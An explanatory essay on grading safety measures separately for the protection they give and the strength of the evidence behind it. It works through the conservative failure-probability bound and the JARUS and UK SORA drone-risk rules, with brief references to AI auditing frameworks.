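# Two-axis grading of safety measures: the protection they give and the evidence behind it

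## Why protection and evidence are graded separately

Two-axis grading gives each safety measure two marks, one for how much it reduces a risk and one for how strong the evidence is that it does. Aviation authorities have written it into their rules for drone flights. Security and aircraft certification make the same distinction in other ways, and a few researchers have recently tried two-axis grading on AI companies and AI models.

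Suppose a company claims that its parachute prevents 99% of the deaths that would happen without it, and nobody outside the company has tested it. A rival claims only 90% for a plainer parachute, but outside laboratories have drop-tested that one many times, in many conditions, and the figure held up. To say which is safer, somebody has to decide how much to discount the untested claim. Anyone who gives each parachute a single score has already made that decision, usually without showing it.

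Here, a safety measure is anything people put in place to reduce a risk, such as a parachute, a software check, or a filter on an AI model's outputs. Its protection grade rates how much it reduces the risk if it works as its maker claims. Its evidence grade rates how well tests, data and analysis support that claim. The drone rules call these two qualities integrity and assurance. JARUS's *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024), the work of an international group of aviation authorities, defines integrity as how good a measure is at reducing risk, and assurance as the degree of certainty behind that.

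The protection grade assumes that a measure works as its maker claims, so the 99% parachute gets a high protection grade even though nobody has checked the 99%. The doubt about that figure lowers the evidence grade, where a buyer can see it, so the high protection grade is not generous to the maker. Lowering the protection grade as well would count the same doubt twice.

Evidence is independent when it was produced or checked by someone other than the party that makes the claim and gains from it. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) is a scheme for rating AI agents, which are programs in which a language model plans and takes actions. It follows standard usage in calling the developer the first party, an adopter the second party, and anyone independent of both a third party. A skydiving club that tests parachutes before buying them is a second party, with interests of its own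 but no interest in overstating the maker's figures. Independence is also different from thoroughness. If the maker's logs are honest, its ten thousand logged drops may well be better evidence than three by an outside laboratory, but people want outside tests because the logs might not be honest. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that letting companies assess themselves has a mixed record in many industries.

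### The two grades move independently

A single score works for a measure that is strong and well proven, or weak and unproven, but it misleads when the strength and the evidence differ. Naik and colleagues address one such case directly. They give a strong mechanism that an agent's developers have only described in their documentation the top rating for the mechanism and close to the lowest level for the evidence.

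People more often forget the opposite case, a weak measure with excellent evidence. Brundage and colleagues note that an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. If a laboratory drops a parachute five thousand times and it fails on a third of the drops, it gets a top evidence grade even though it is unsafe to use. "Highly assured" describes only how well we know the quality of a product, though it sounds like praise for the product itself.

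The two grades can also change independently over time. Another month of testing leaves a parachute unchanged but may change its evidence grade considerably. *Confidence* (Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright, 2007), a paper on safety arguments for computer-based systems, observes that engineers often do analysis and verification that raise their confidence in a system without altering it, especially with software. A redesigned canopy might open more reliably than the old one, but the old drop tests would not cover it, so the protection grade would rise while the evidence grade fell.

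Much UK safety regulation rests on the principle that a failure rate should be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). A British study group on computers in the nuclear industry discussed a separate companion principle, ACARP, under which one should be as confident as reasonably practicable that the failure rate is that low. Nobody had adopted ACARP by 2011, although the industry's assessment principles, reissued in 2006, did require independent "confidence-building" for safety systems.

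Across different measures the two grades can take any combination, but for one measure with a fixed body of evidence, a higher protection grade means a lower evidence grade. Bloomfield and colleagues show this with the safety integrity levels of IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. Level 2 means a failure probability between one in 1,000 and one in 100 each time the system has to act, and level 1 means between one in 100 and one in 10. In one of their examples, the assessor's most likely value is in the middle of level 2, with wide uncertainty around it. The assessor can be about 67% confident that the system meets level 2 or better, and 99.9% confident that it meets level 1 or better. The same evidence therefore lets the assessor choose between a stronger claim with less confidence and a weaker claim with more. An evidence grade means little unless the reader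 knows exactly which claim it applies to.

### A bound that joins the two

A jumper still has to choose one parachute, and two separate grades do not determine which one. Where both grades can be expressed as probabilities, a short derivation combines them.

Suppose the maker claims that the parachute fails with probability at most y. Write x for the doubt about that claim, meaning the probability that it is false. With probability 1 − x the claim is true, and the chance of failure is then at most y. With probability x the claim is false, and a false claim puts no limit on how bad the parachute might be. So assume the worst, that it fails every time. Weighting the two cases and adding them gives

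chance of failure ≤ (1 − x) · y + x · 1 = x + y − xy.

For the untested parachute, y is 0.01. Say that a careful jumper puts the doubt at 0.30. The bound is 0.30 + 0.01 − 0.003 = 0.307. For the tested one, y is 0.10 and the doubt might be 0.01, which gives 0.10 + 0.01 − 0.001 = 0.109. On this reckoning the parachute with the far better claim has a bound nearly three times as high. (The two doubts are inventions for the example. In real cases somebody has to judge them, and that is the hard part.)

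The formula is simpler when written as the guaranteed chance that the parachute works, which is (1 − x)(1 − y), or confidence times protection. This gives 0.70 × 0.99 = 0.693 for the untested parachute and 0.99 × 0.90 = 0.891 for the tested one. The bound on the chance of failure is never below the larger of x and y and never more than twice the larger, so the larger one largely determines it. If the maker of the 99% parachute improved the claim to 99.99% and the doubt did not change, the bound would fall only from 0.307 to 0.300. Halving the doubt instead would lower it to 0.159.

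Bloomfield and colleagues at the Centre for Software Reliability at City University in London derived the formula in 2007. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) developed it at length in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*. Their running example was the licensing of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in the early 1990s. Its software-based protection system was originally required to fail at most once in 10,000 demands, but the experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant then found that at most one failure in 1,000 demands would be enough, partly because a stronger claim could be made for a simpler hardware backup, and the regulators accepted the system on that basis. At one stage, the reasoning seems to have been that reasonable confidence in the one in 10,000 figure justified claiming one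 in 1,000 and treating that claim as certain. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues examined whether this step is ever legitimate.

Protection and evidence can be combined into one number, but that number describes one person's beliefs about one use of the system. An expert who accepts a claimed failure probability y with confidence 1 − x must believe that the probability of failure "on a randomly selected demand" is smaller than x + y − xy. Bishop and colleagues warn against using this number in a calculation for many uses. For ten jumps with the untested parachute, raising 0.693, the worst-case chance of surviving one jump, to the tenth power gives a survival chance of under 3%. But if the maker's claim is true, it is true for all ten jumps, so the correct worst-case figure is 0.70 × 0.99¹⁰, about 63%.

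### What the worst-case assumption costs

To treat one in 1,000 as certain by this route, an expert needs 99.91% confidence that the true figure is below one in 10,000. Bishop and colleagues call the approach very conservative and doubt that it has much practical use when it rests on prior belief alone. Bloomfield and colleagues call it unforgiving because, for a requirement of one in 100,000, the expert would need more than 99.999% confidence. They say experts would hardly ever express that much confidence, and others would not believe them if they did.

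Nearly all of that penalty comes from assuming that a false claim means certain failure. A parachute that falls short of 99% probably doesn't fail every time, and might still work 95% or 80% of the time. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) replaces the 1 in the derivation with a fallback figure, the worst failure probability that an assessor finds credible if the claim turns out false. Suppose a jumper is sure that neither parachute could fail more than 20% of the time. The untested one then comes to 0.70 × 0.01 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.067, and the tested one to 0.99 × 0.10 + 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.101. This reverses the order, and the untested parachute keeps the better bound for any fallback below roughly 32%. So the worst-case assumption raises both figures and, in this example, also decides which parachute to wear. A person who disagrees with the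 verdict ought to argue about the fallback figure.

The milder version does not remove doubt, though. Bishop and colleagues give an example with a claim of one failure in a billion, 99% confidence that it is true, and a fallback of one in 1,000 if it is false. The bound comes out at about one in 100,000, ten thousand times worse than the claim. Proving a stronger claim at the same confidence would barely change the risk in early operation.

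The effect also appears without assuming a worst case. Bloomfield and colleagues gave twelve safety experts a case study of a protection system and asked them to judge its failure probability. Three gave it a very high failure rate. The other nine were about 90% confident that it met level 2 or better, yet the average failure probability implied by their answers was 0.01, the boundary between levels 1 and 2. The true value of a small probability can be much further above the best guess than below it, so uncertainty raises the average. Twelve people judging one system is weak evidence about experts in general, but this asymmetry is hard to avoid for any quantity that cannot go below zero.

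Part of the doubt x comes from sampling and is easy to compute. A system that survives 4,602 demands without failure supports, with 99% confidence, the claim that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands. The calculation assumes that the test demands resemble real ones and that the testers never miss a failure, and doubt about those assumptions adds to x. The 2024 paper cites the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as cases where careful prior assessments went badly wrong. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, calls the expensive analyses behind such claims "so often wrong". Good statistics on how often they are wrong, and by how much, are mostly missing, and the 2024 paper asks companies and regulators to collect them.

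The same problem arose in physics, with much higher stakes, over the safety of the Large Hadron Collider. In *Probing the Improbable* (2008), Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg split the risk into the same two cases: the safety argument is sound, or it isn't. The safety argument for an earlier collider had contained a significant flaw that experts at the time did not notice. They assumed, for the sake of discussion, that only one in 10,000 arguments of similar merit has a serious error. They still thought it overly bold, without further argument, to put the chance of disaster below 0.15% if the argument is flawed. Multiplying the two figures gives a risk of about one in seven million, however small the risk calculated in the safety report.

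Experience lowers the bound. One successful use rules out "fails every time", and each further success makes it less plausible that the system is very bad. The 2011 paper tabulates this for a claim of one failure in 2,000 held with 99% confidence. Before any use, the worst-case bound is about 0.0105. After fifty uses without a failure, it is 0.00057, slightly above the claimed 0.0005. With 90% initial confidence, the same fifty uses lower it from 0.10 to 0.0013. Drop tests with dummies can supply that record cheaply for a parachute, but if a system's first failure would be a catastrophe, people have to bear the risk of the early uses while the bound is still high.

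### Four ways to use two grades

Anyone who holds both grades has to do something with them. Four approaches recur:

1. Report the pair and let the reader weigh it, much as *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, keeps the test result, the assessment of the evidence and the decision to deploy as separate records.
2. Take the minimum, so that the lower grade becomes the combined grade, which is the rule JARUS gives for drone flights.
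3. Average them, usually with weights, as when *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives evidence that a company's assurance processes are sufficient a 40% weight in a score.
4. Let the severity of the hazard fix the evidence required, as aircraft certifiers do, so that a measure against a fatal crash needs far more proof than one against a nuisance.

The bound gives some reason to prefer the minimum to the average. The worse of x and y roughly determines the bound, so taking the lower grade is a coarse version of the same arithmetic. Averaging would let a very strong claim offset a serious doubt about it. Suppose each grade step stands for a factor of ten, and consider a claim of one failure in a million with a doubt of one in ten. Averaging the steps gives about one in 3,000, while the bound is just over one in ten. This reasoning falls short of a proof, because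 nobody has tied the drone rules' labels of low, medium and high to values of x and y. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) also applies the minimum across the parts of a system, giving the whole system the rating of the lowest-rated stage of its life cycle.

Multiplying the two grades works badly when the evidence grade is a label with a number attached, even though the guaranteed chance of survival is confidence times protection. Naik and colleagues multiply them, and in their scheme a strong mechanism that exists only in documentation scores 0.50, while an adequate one visible in the code scores 0.47. They say that their evidence credits are not probabilities, and they publish the two profiles beside the combined score so that readers can tell such cases apart.

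Basing the required evidence on the severity of the accident avoids the arithmetic. The regulator decides beforehand how much proof is required for each kind of accident, and approves a measure only if its maker supplies that proof.

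## The drone rules that grade integrity and assurance

Drone regulators use two grades in the Specific Operations Risk Assessment, or SORA, a method for deciding whether a medium-risk drone flight is safe enough to allow. JARUS, the Joint Authorities for Rulemaking on Unmanned Systems, published version 1.0 in June 2017, version 2.0 in January 2019 and version 2.5 in May 2024. Its members are national aviation authorities, but the contributors to version 2.5 also include people from Wing, Zipline, DJI and Amazon Prime Air, which build or fly drones, and a Wing employee co-led the task force for the main text. Since version 2.0, JARUS's *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA)* (2019), the aim has been to establish "a sufficient level of confidence" that an operation can go ahead safely. The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, adopted the version 2.5 text with light edits in its *Acceptable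 Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025).

Flights of very low risk fall into an "open" category and are exempt from the method, while the riskiest need certification, much as crewed aircraft do. For flights in between, JARUS set a target of less than one death per million flight hours among uninvolved people on the ground. For mid-air collisions with crewed aircraft, the target is less than one per ten million flight hours where pilots mostly avoid each other by sight, and less than one per billion where air traffic controllers separate them. JARUS chose these figures so that drones would put bystanders at no greater risk than crewed aviation does. Because the targets are rates, a drone fleet that flew a million hours a year could meet the ground target and still kill nearly one person a year on average.

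### The ten steps

In step 1 the applicant describes the flight. In steps 2 and 3 the applicant works out a ground risk class by reading a starting class, from 1 to 10, off a table of drone sizes and population densities, then subtracting points for measures that protect people below. Steps 4 to 6 deal with crewed aircraft. The applicant finds an air risk class from a to d, lowers it where possible by choosing a quieter time or place, and meets requirements for detecting and avoiding other aircraft.

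In step 7, a second table converts the two classes into a Specific Assurance and Integrity Level, or SAIL, from I to VI. Step 8 covers containment, meaning how reliably the drone stays out of neighbouring areas. In step 9, the SAIL sets the level at which the applicant must meet each of 17 safety objectives, such as those for maintenance, crew training and design. In step 10, the applicant collects the evidence in a portfolio for the authority.

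JARUS includes a break after step 9, when the applicant and the authority can agree on what the applicant must show, and how, before anyone assembles the full evidence. Agreeing on the standard first makes it harder for either side to change it once the results are in.

### Integrity, assurance and their minimum

JARUS gives each measure and each safety objective a low, medium or high level of integrity (the protection grade) and of assurance (the evidence grade). A matrix combines the two into a single level that JARUS calls robustness:

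| | Low assurance | Medium assurance | High assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low integrity** | Low | Low | Low |
| **Medium integrity** | Low | Medium | Medium |
| **High integrity** | Low | Medium | High |

Robustness equals the lower of the two grades. In JARUS's example, a measure with medium integrity and low assurance has low robustness. Five of the nine combinations give low robustness, three give medium and one gives high.

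A measure can also rate below the lowest level in the matrix. UK CAA's *Annex B*, the British aviation authority's version of the SORA annex on ground risk, assigns an integrity of "None" to a measure that does nothing to reduce the risk. It also requires applicants to meet every applicable criterion for a level of robustness before claiming that level, so a single unmet criterion, such as one on crew training, lowers the rating of the whole measure.

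### Declared, supplied or verified

The three assurance levels differ in who has looked at the evidence. At the low level, the applicant declares that the measure has the required integrity. JARUS expects the applicant to have obtained the necessary evidence first, but to submit it only if the authority asks. At the medium level, the applicant submits the evidence, usually test results or operational data, and the authority validates the applicant's statement and "the existence of the evidence". At the high level, a competent third party verifies that the integrity is acceptable, and the authority considers that party's report. The authority may act as the third party itself.

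Low assurance can therefore cover both a careful operator with extensive evidence that nobody else has reviewed and a careless one who made the declaration without any, and the authority can't tell them apart without asking. Medium assurance is also weaker than it sounds. Going by the general description, the authority has to confirm that evidence exists, but JARUS leaves open how closely the authority should examine its quality.

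Nothing in these descriptions fixes how much evidence is enough. Suppose that a parachute either opens and prevents all harm, or fails and prevents none. Twenty-nine drops without a failure support, with 95% confidence, the claim that it opens at least 90% of the time. The claim of 99% needs 299 drops. JARUS gives no such numbers in the main text, so a third party has to judge whether thirty drops will do for a 99% claim. (On this arithmetic they won't, unless there is other evidence.)

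The annexes to SORA contain specific criteria for each measure, which JARUS gives precedence over the general descriptions. The two can differ greatly. The general description of medium assurance calls for supporting evidence, typically from tests or operations. But under UK CAA's *M2*, the British criteria for measures that soften a drone's impact, a drone that weighs no more than 900 g and flies no faster than 19 m/s may automatically meet the medium assurance requirement for technical design. The weight and speed on its data sheet can then replace the supporting evidence.

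### One parachute, three outcomes

Suppose a drone with a parachute is 3 m across, can fly at up to 35 m/s, and is flown over a suburb with fewer than 5,000 people per square kilometre. For a drone of this size and speed, JARUS sets the starting class at 3 where there are fewer than 5 people per square kilometre and adds 1 each time that limit rises tenfold, so the starting class over the suburb is 6.

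The starting class depends on the highest population density anywhere under the flight area and its safety buffer. According to *SORA 2.5 and the population density problem*, an article by the consultancy Egis, operators used to average the density over the route, and JARUS explains in Annex F that averaging suits crewed aviation better. A parachute can raise the starting class. It changes how the drone comes down, so JARUS has the applicant redraw the buffer, and a wider buffer may include a denser neighbourhood.

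In step 3 the applicant subtracts points according to the robustness of each measure:

| Measure | Low robustness | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1(A) Sheltering under roofs | 1 | 2 | not available |
| M1(B) Operational restrictions | none | 1 | 2 |
| M1(C) Ground observation | 1 | not available | not available |
| M2 Softer impact | none | 1 | 2 |

One point stands for a cut in risk by a factor of roughly ten, or 90%. Traficom, the Finnish authority, uses the same conversion in its *SORA risk assessment*.

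The parachute comes under M2. For high integrity, the UK CAA requires that it cut the risk to uninvolved people by about two orders of magnitude, or 99%. The medium target is about 90%, and an industry guide, EU Drone Port's *How to mitigate ground risk*, spells out the calculation behind it:

lethality × (claimed critical area ÷ nominal critical area) ≤ 0.1

Lethality is the chance that an impact kills the person it hits. The critical area is the ground where a crash would kill anyone standing there. The nominal figure is the standard one, and the claimed figure is the applicant's. A parachute that lowers lethality to 0.25 and shrinks the critical area to 40% of the nominal figure just passes, since 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1.

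EASA's *Means of Compliance with Light-UAS.2512* (2024), a proposal for M2 at high robustness, bars applicants from claiming credit on the grounds that a falling drone will probably miss everybody, because the ground risk class already accounts for that.

The assurance criteria cover training as well as the parachute. At the medium level, the UK CAA requires a competency-based training syllabus, theoretical and practical training for the remote crew, relevant training for the people who install and maintain the device, and evidence of compliance with the integrity requirements. At high robustness, all the medium requirements still apply except the assurance for technical design, which is presumably replaced by a stricter requirement. Under JARUS's general description, that requirement would be verification by a competent third party.

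Suppose the parachute really does cut the risk by 99%, the operator meets the criteria on procedures and training in each case, and the cases differ only in how thoroughly anyone has checked the claim. Suppose also that the flight is in air risk class b, where the chance of meeting another aircraft is low but not negligible.

| Evidence for the 99% claim | Robustness | Points | Final ground class | SAIL | Objectives at high robustness, of 17 |
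|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A third party has verified it | High | 2 | 4 | III | 1 |
| The applicant has supplied test data | Medium | 1 | 5 | IV | 4 |
| The applicant has declared it | Low | 0 | 6 | V | 14 |

The last column comes from counting entries in JARUS's list of objectives. At SAIL III, only the operating procedures have to reach high robustness. SAIL IV adds the operator's competence, outside services such as navigation that the flight relies on, and a design fit for bad conditions. At SAIL V, nearly every objective has to reach high robustness, including those for the manufacturer's competence, the control link and maintenance. An operator who saves money by only declaring that the parachute is adequate may have to pay for third-party checks on most of the rest of the operation.

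The target limits deaths per flight hour, which equal the rate at which operators lose control of the drone multiplied by the deaths each loss of control causes. If a parachute makes each loss a hundred times less deadly, the same target permits a hundred times as many losses, so an operator who gets credit for the parachute faces lighter requirements elsewhere. If the parachute then does nothing, the flight could exceed its permitted death rate by a factor of a hundred. It is therefore sensible to withhold credit until somebody has shown that the parachute works, even if it probably does.

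### When the points buy nothing

The full table for step 7 looks like this:

| | Ground class 2 or lower | Ground class 3 | Ground class 4 | Ground class 5 | Ground class 6 | Ground class 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Air class a** | I | II | III | IV | V | VI |
| **Air class b** | II | II | III | IV | V | VI |
| **Air class c** | IV | IV | IV | IV | V | VI |
| **Air class d** | VI | VI | VI | VI | VI | VI |

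A flight above class 7 belongs in the certified category. Each entry in the table is the higher of the levels that the ground risk and the air risk would each require alone. Similarly, the worse of the integrity and assurance grades determines robustness.

This limits how far the parachute can lower the SAIL. In air class c, the declared parachute gives SAIL V, and both the supported and the verified one give SAIL IV, so the third party's work brings no further reduction. In air class d, the result is SAIL VI whatever the operator does to reduce ground risk, because softening a crash does not protect the passengers of an aircraft that the drone might hit.

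A lower SAIL eases the requirements on keeping control of the drone, but it can also raise the step 8 requirements for containment, which means stopping a runaway drone from reaching neighbouring areas. For example, a 3 m drone that roofs would stop might fly next to areas that average between 5,000 and 50,000 people per square kilometre, with no gathering above 40,000 people nearby. JARUS requires only low containment for this flight at SAIL III, but medium containment at SAIL II.

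### Why a declaration is enough for a roof

Sheltering, or M1(A), gives credit for people being indoors. JARUS gives one point, a tenfold reduction in claimed risk, if it expects the drone not to penetrate a standard dwelling and the drone does not fly over large open-air assemblies. Low robustness is enough for this point, so a declaration can secure it, although a declaration earns no credit for a parachute.

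The difference looks defensible. An authority can judge much of the sheltering claim from a map and the drone's size and speed, and sheltering doesn't depend on anything on board working. A parachute has to deploy on a drone that has already gone wrong, and an inspector can learn little about whether it will by looking at it. A false declaration about a parachute is also harder to catch before an accident. JARUS considers it especially important to ensure the robustness of technical measures such as parachutes.

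With one point for sheltering and two for a verified parachute, the example drone drops from class 6 to class 3, which means SAIL II in air class b. No objective then has to reach high robustness. (However many M1 measures an operator stacks up, they cannot bring the class below that of ground from which the operator excludes all bystanders.)

A "low" rating has no fixed value in SORA. It earns a point for the shelter of roofs and for ground observation, but none for parachutes or operational restrictions. The annexes and the credit table set what each level means for each measure. Another field that adopted the three-by-three matrix would also need its own definitions and credits, which are harder to produce than the matrix.

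### What the minimum hides

A low robustness level doesn't show whether the operator needs more testing or a better parachute. Less information is lost in SORA than would be in a public rating, because an authority can look at the separate criteria in the application, and the combined level is used mainly to decide how much credit the measure gets.

Medium robustness covers cases that deserve different amounts of trust. Under the minimum rule, a 99% parachute with test data and a 90% parachute with third-party verification both earn one point. The 90% parachute has no margin for error, because it cuts the risk tenfold only if it fully meets its claim. The 99% parachute could fall well short of its claim and still cut the risk tenfold.

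The rule also shapes what operators pay for. An operator with medium grades on both axes has to raise both to earn the second point. That may well be the right incentive when a claim is badly out of line with its evidence. But if evidence already supports the 90% figure for an operator's parachute, the points give the operator no reason to commission an outside check of it.

Taking the lower of the two grades assumes that they can be compared, though integrity and assurance measure different things. By putting both on one scale, JARUS in effect judges that a merely declared measure deserves as little credit as a weak one. That judgement may be wise, but it is a policy choice that does not follow from the definitions of integrity and assurance.

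### Adding and subtracting points

In *Towards a Rigorous Basis for Specific Operations Risk Assessment of UAS* (2018), Denney, Pai and Johnson of NASA's Ames Research Center examined version 1.0 of the method and the draft of version 2.0, drawing on a drone safety case of their own that had passed regulatory scrutiny. They found the method practical and attractive to adopt, but they also found several inconsistencies, the most serious in the arithmetic.

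Their objection is that risk classes and credits are ordinal, like finishing positions in a race. Second place is ahead of fourth, but the positions do not show by how much, and subtracting one from another gives no distance. Class 7 minus 2 equals class 5 only if a point of credit and a step between classes represent the same amount of risk. Version 1.0 had credits running from a four-point reduction to a one-point increase, and as far as Denney and colleagues knew, JARUS had given no basis for treating the units as equal. They warned that the subtraction could give false assurance, above all in high-risk operations. (Their numerical illustration assigns lower probabilities to higher risk classes, which is backwards, but the argument doesn't depend on it.)

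One of their remedies was to replace the numbers with labels such as "GRC-5", so that people would not subtract them. JARUS already used letters for air risk. The other was to state how much risk each class and each credit represents. Version 2.5 does roughly this for credits. Each point represents a factor of about ten in risk, and the population bands also go up by factors of ten. Subtracting points then amounts to dividing risks, which is valid on a logarithmic scale.

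The point system works reasonably well as long as the reductions really are tenfold. Class 6 in the example covers 500 to 5,000 people per square kilometre. At 4,900 people per square kilometre, a 90% reduction leaves the equivalent of 490, which belongs in class 5. An 85% reduction leaves 735, which is still in class 6, although an authority might accept 85% as approximately 90% and grant the point. A measure that falls well short gets no credit alone. JARUS lets authorities credit several partial measures together, so two that each cut the risk by 70% could be worth a point, because together they leave 9% of the risk (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09).

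That sum assumes that the measures work independently, and Denney and colleagues warn that a common cause can make this assumption false. Suppose a drone is heavy enough to go through a roof at full speed but not under its parachute. The parachute works 99% of the time and prevents all harm when it does, and 90% of people are indoors. An authority that gave two points for the parachute and one for the roofs would be assuming a thousandfold reduction. But when the parachute fails, the drone can go through the roofs and everyone is exposed, so the true reduction is a hundredfold.

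Three ordinal steps can therefore carry tenfold credits for integrity if each step is defined by a number, as in the M2 criteria. Assurance has no such numbers, and a verified M2 measure earns two points, the full value of a 99% reduction, as if no doubt remained. By the worst-case bound x + y − xy, a 5% doubt about the 99% claim leaves up to about 6% of the original risk, which is closer to one point than to two. Even if the worst case is too harsh, the two-point credit leaves little room for error by the third party.

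Denney and colleagues propose defining integrity as the probability that a barrier does not fail dangerously. Since nobody knows this probability exactly, they would describe it by a probability distribution, with a wider spread meaning lower assurance. JARUS could then divide both quantities into intervals labelled low, medium and high. Denney and colleagues also suggest reading the credit as the base-ten logarithm of integrity. This can't be right as stated, because an integrity of 0.99 has a logarithm close to zero. The formula works for the chance of dangerous failure, which here is 0.01 and has a logarithm of −2.

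The proposal would give the levels a definite meaning, but the width of a distribution shows how much evidence there is, not whether it is genuine. JARUS's levels depend on who has checked the evidence, so an invented test record is more likely to be caught, but they are much worse for distinguishing thirty test drops from three hundred. A full evidence grade needs to cover both the amount of evidence and who has checked it.

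Denney and colleagues' worked example shows how easily assurance is left out once integrity is expressed as a number. They assign five barriers against a mid-air collision integrities of 0.99 for ground-based surveillance, 0.99 for avoidance manoeuvres, 0.5 for emergency procedures, 0.999 for an independent flight-abort mechanism and 0.9 for the pilot's actions. If a collision required all five to fail independently, about five threats in a billion would get through. The values are order-of-magnitude estimates from operational data, simulations, manufacturers' specifications or conservative assumptions, and the calculation treats them alike whatever their source. They leave uncertainty analysis for later work. They acknowledge that barriers made of software or people are hard to quantify, and suggest either arguing for them in words or initially assuming that each is as likely to fail as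 to work.

### What version 2.5 answers

Denney and colleagues also objected that version 1.0 put flights beyond the pilot's sight in a higher ground risk class than the same flights within it. Over a gathering of people, the class was 8 beyond sight and 7 within it. They found nothing in the underlying model to suggest that distance from the pilot makes a crash more likely or worse for people on the ground. In version 2.5, JARUS moved the distinction from the table of starting classes to the mitigations. It is unclear whether JARUS made this change because of the paper, though a Marcus Johnson of NASA is among the contributors to that version.

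The larger complaint was that JARUS had barely explained where its classes and credits came from. JARUS responded with Annex F of version 2.5, which sets out the theoretical basis for ground risk. EASA (2023) told drone operators at a briefing that the annex contains "all details and justification" for the ground risk classes, and that applicants normally don't need to consult it. JARUS rebuilt the table of starting classes using the annex, which also explains the target of one death per million hours. An applicant who considers the starting class too cautious for a particular drone can use the annex's mathematical model to calculate another. The class is now the rounded result of a calculation that an outsider can check, rather than only a ranking.

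Andrew Shelley objects that SORA's ground risk keeps rising even where the probability of a fatality does not. His paper, summarised in C-UAS Hub's *Ground Risk Model for UAVs*, proposes an alternative with finer population bands based on New Zealand's official statistics. Some of the rise is justified because a larger drone sweeps a larger area when it crashes, so his objection applies where that is no longer true.

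The weakest step comes after the ground risk class. JARUS calls the SAIL "not quantitative", yet also describes it as inversely proportional to the acceptable rate of losing control. Read literally, that would allow half as many losses at SAIL IV as at SAIL II, whereas the tenfold steps in ground risk imply something nearer a hundredth. More importantly, the operator is supposed to achieve the lower rate by meeting the 17 objectives at the required robustness, but the main text has no figures showing that meeting them produces that rate. JARUS presents the list as "the collected experience of many experts" and a solid starting point. It may be, but experts only believe that a drone meeting every objective at the right level will lose control rarely enough, and it would take flight records to show whether they are right.

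## How drone regulators check the evidence in practice

The United Kingdom's version of the method, UK SORA, took effect on 23 April 2025, as Mortimer reported in *Publication of CAP722B Edition 5, UK SORA AMC/GM and RPC AMC/GM* (2025). It replaced the operating safety case, in which an operator argued for the safety of a whole operation in three volumes: a manual, a description of the drone and a risk assessment. The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) kept JARUS's matrix and its minimum rule in *AMC1 to Article 11 Conducting a UK Specific Operation Risk Assessment*, the main text of UK SORA, but changed who has to submit evidence and who reads it.

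### Evidence at every level

JARUS accepts a declaration at low assurance, but the CAA decided in December 2023 that British applicants would instead submit their evidence from the start. It explained in its *UK Specific Operations Risk Assessment (UK SORA) Consultation* (2024) that an online application service made this quick and simple compared with paper systems elsewhere. Under the adopted rules, the CAA can still accept a declaration for some requirements.

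A regulator may not read all the evidence an operator submits. In *UK Specific Operations Risk Assessment (UK SORA) methodology* (2024), the CAA proposed always checking six of the eight safety objectives that apply at SAIL I under the adopted rules, and eight of the eleven at SAIL II. It would check all of them from SAIL III upwards. An unusual design or worrying safety data could prompt extra checks at the two lowest levels, but otherwise the CAA might not read the evidence on maintenance, for example.

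Requiring operators to upload a test report is useful even if nobody reads it. An operator with no test data can sign an optimistic declaration without quite lying, but would have to forge a report to upload one. If the CAA later has doubts, it already has the file, so the operator can't put one together after the event.

If everyone supplies evidence, the difference between low and medium assurance has to come from the detailed requirements. The CAA's guidance on submitting evidence, *GM1 Article 11 Annex A*, separates these into integrity requirements, whose codes end in I, and assurance requirements, whose codes end in A.

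### Containment, from declaration to outside check

One technical requirement that runs through all the levels is containment. Take a 3 m drone that roofs would stop, flying at SAIL II. Under the 2025 rules, the containment level depends on how many people live or gather nearby, and the last column gives what the applicant has to do after a revision in 2026:

| Neighbouring area | Containment | What the applicant does |
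|---|---|---|
| Under 5,000 people per km² on average, no gathering above 40,000 | Low | Declares compliance |
| Under 50,000 people per km² on average, no gathering above 40,000 | Medium | Agrees a compliance basis |
| A gathering of 40,000 to 400,000 within 1 km | High | Submits evidence |

The revision is the CAA's *Decision to amend and adopt revised Acceptable Means of Compliance* (Decision 60), dated 3 July 2026. According to Unmanned Airspace's *UK CAA publishes new AMC and GM for implementing the UK SORA*, applicants now need only a declaration for low containment and an agreed compliance basis for medium containment. A compliance basis is a list of the requirements that the applicant has to meet. The CAA's new guidance also describes a third approach, in which the applicant submits evidence, and this presumably still applies to high containment.

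The CAA has returned to JARUS's general rule for low containment. For medium containment, it may now ask for less than JARUS does, because agreeing on a list of requirements does not confirm that supporting evidence exists. But the CAA has added guidance on collecting and storing evidence, so it probably expects applicants to have some in case it asks.

At the high level, the third party in Britain can be a Recognised Assessment Entity for Flightworthiness, or RAE(F), an assessor that the CAA approves to examine a drone's design, construction and flying characteristics. The CAA sets out the procedure in *Unmanned Aircraft System Operations in UK Airspace* (2025). The applicant first drafts the list of requirements, with a sentence on how the drone meets each one and the title of the document that will prove it. Once the assessor agrees, the applicant supplies the documents. The assessor verifies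 them and can demand more, or attend any test, such as a trial of the system that cuts the motors when the drone strays. It then advises the CAA in a flightworthiness report, and the CAA decides whether the flight can go ahead.

### Assessors whom the applicant chooses

The CAA explains in *Flightworthiness and SAIL Mark* that it expected applications to become too numerous and complex for its own staff, so it created the assessors to do the technical checks on its behalf. It also wanted to act on recommendations from the UK's air accident investigators.

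The CAA's policy does not specify who pays an assessor, but *Has UK SORA Made Drone Safety Better*, an opinion article in sUAS News, counts the assessor's work among applicants' costs. Applicants also choose their own assessor. If one firm fails many drones and another passes nearly all of them, applicants have a reason to choose the second.

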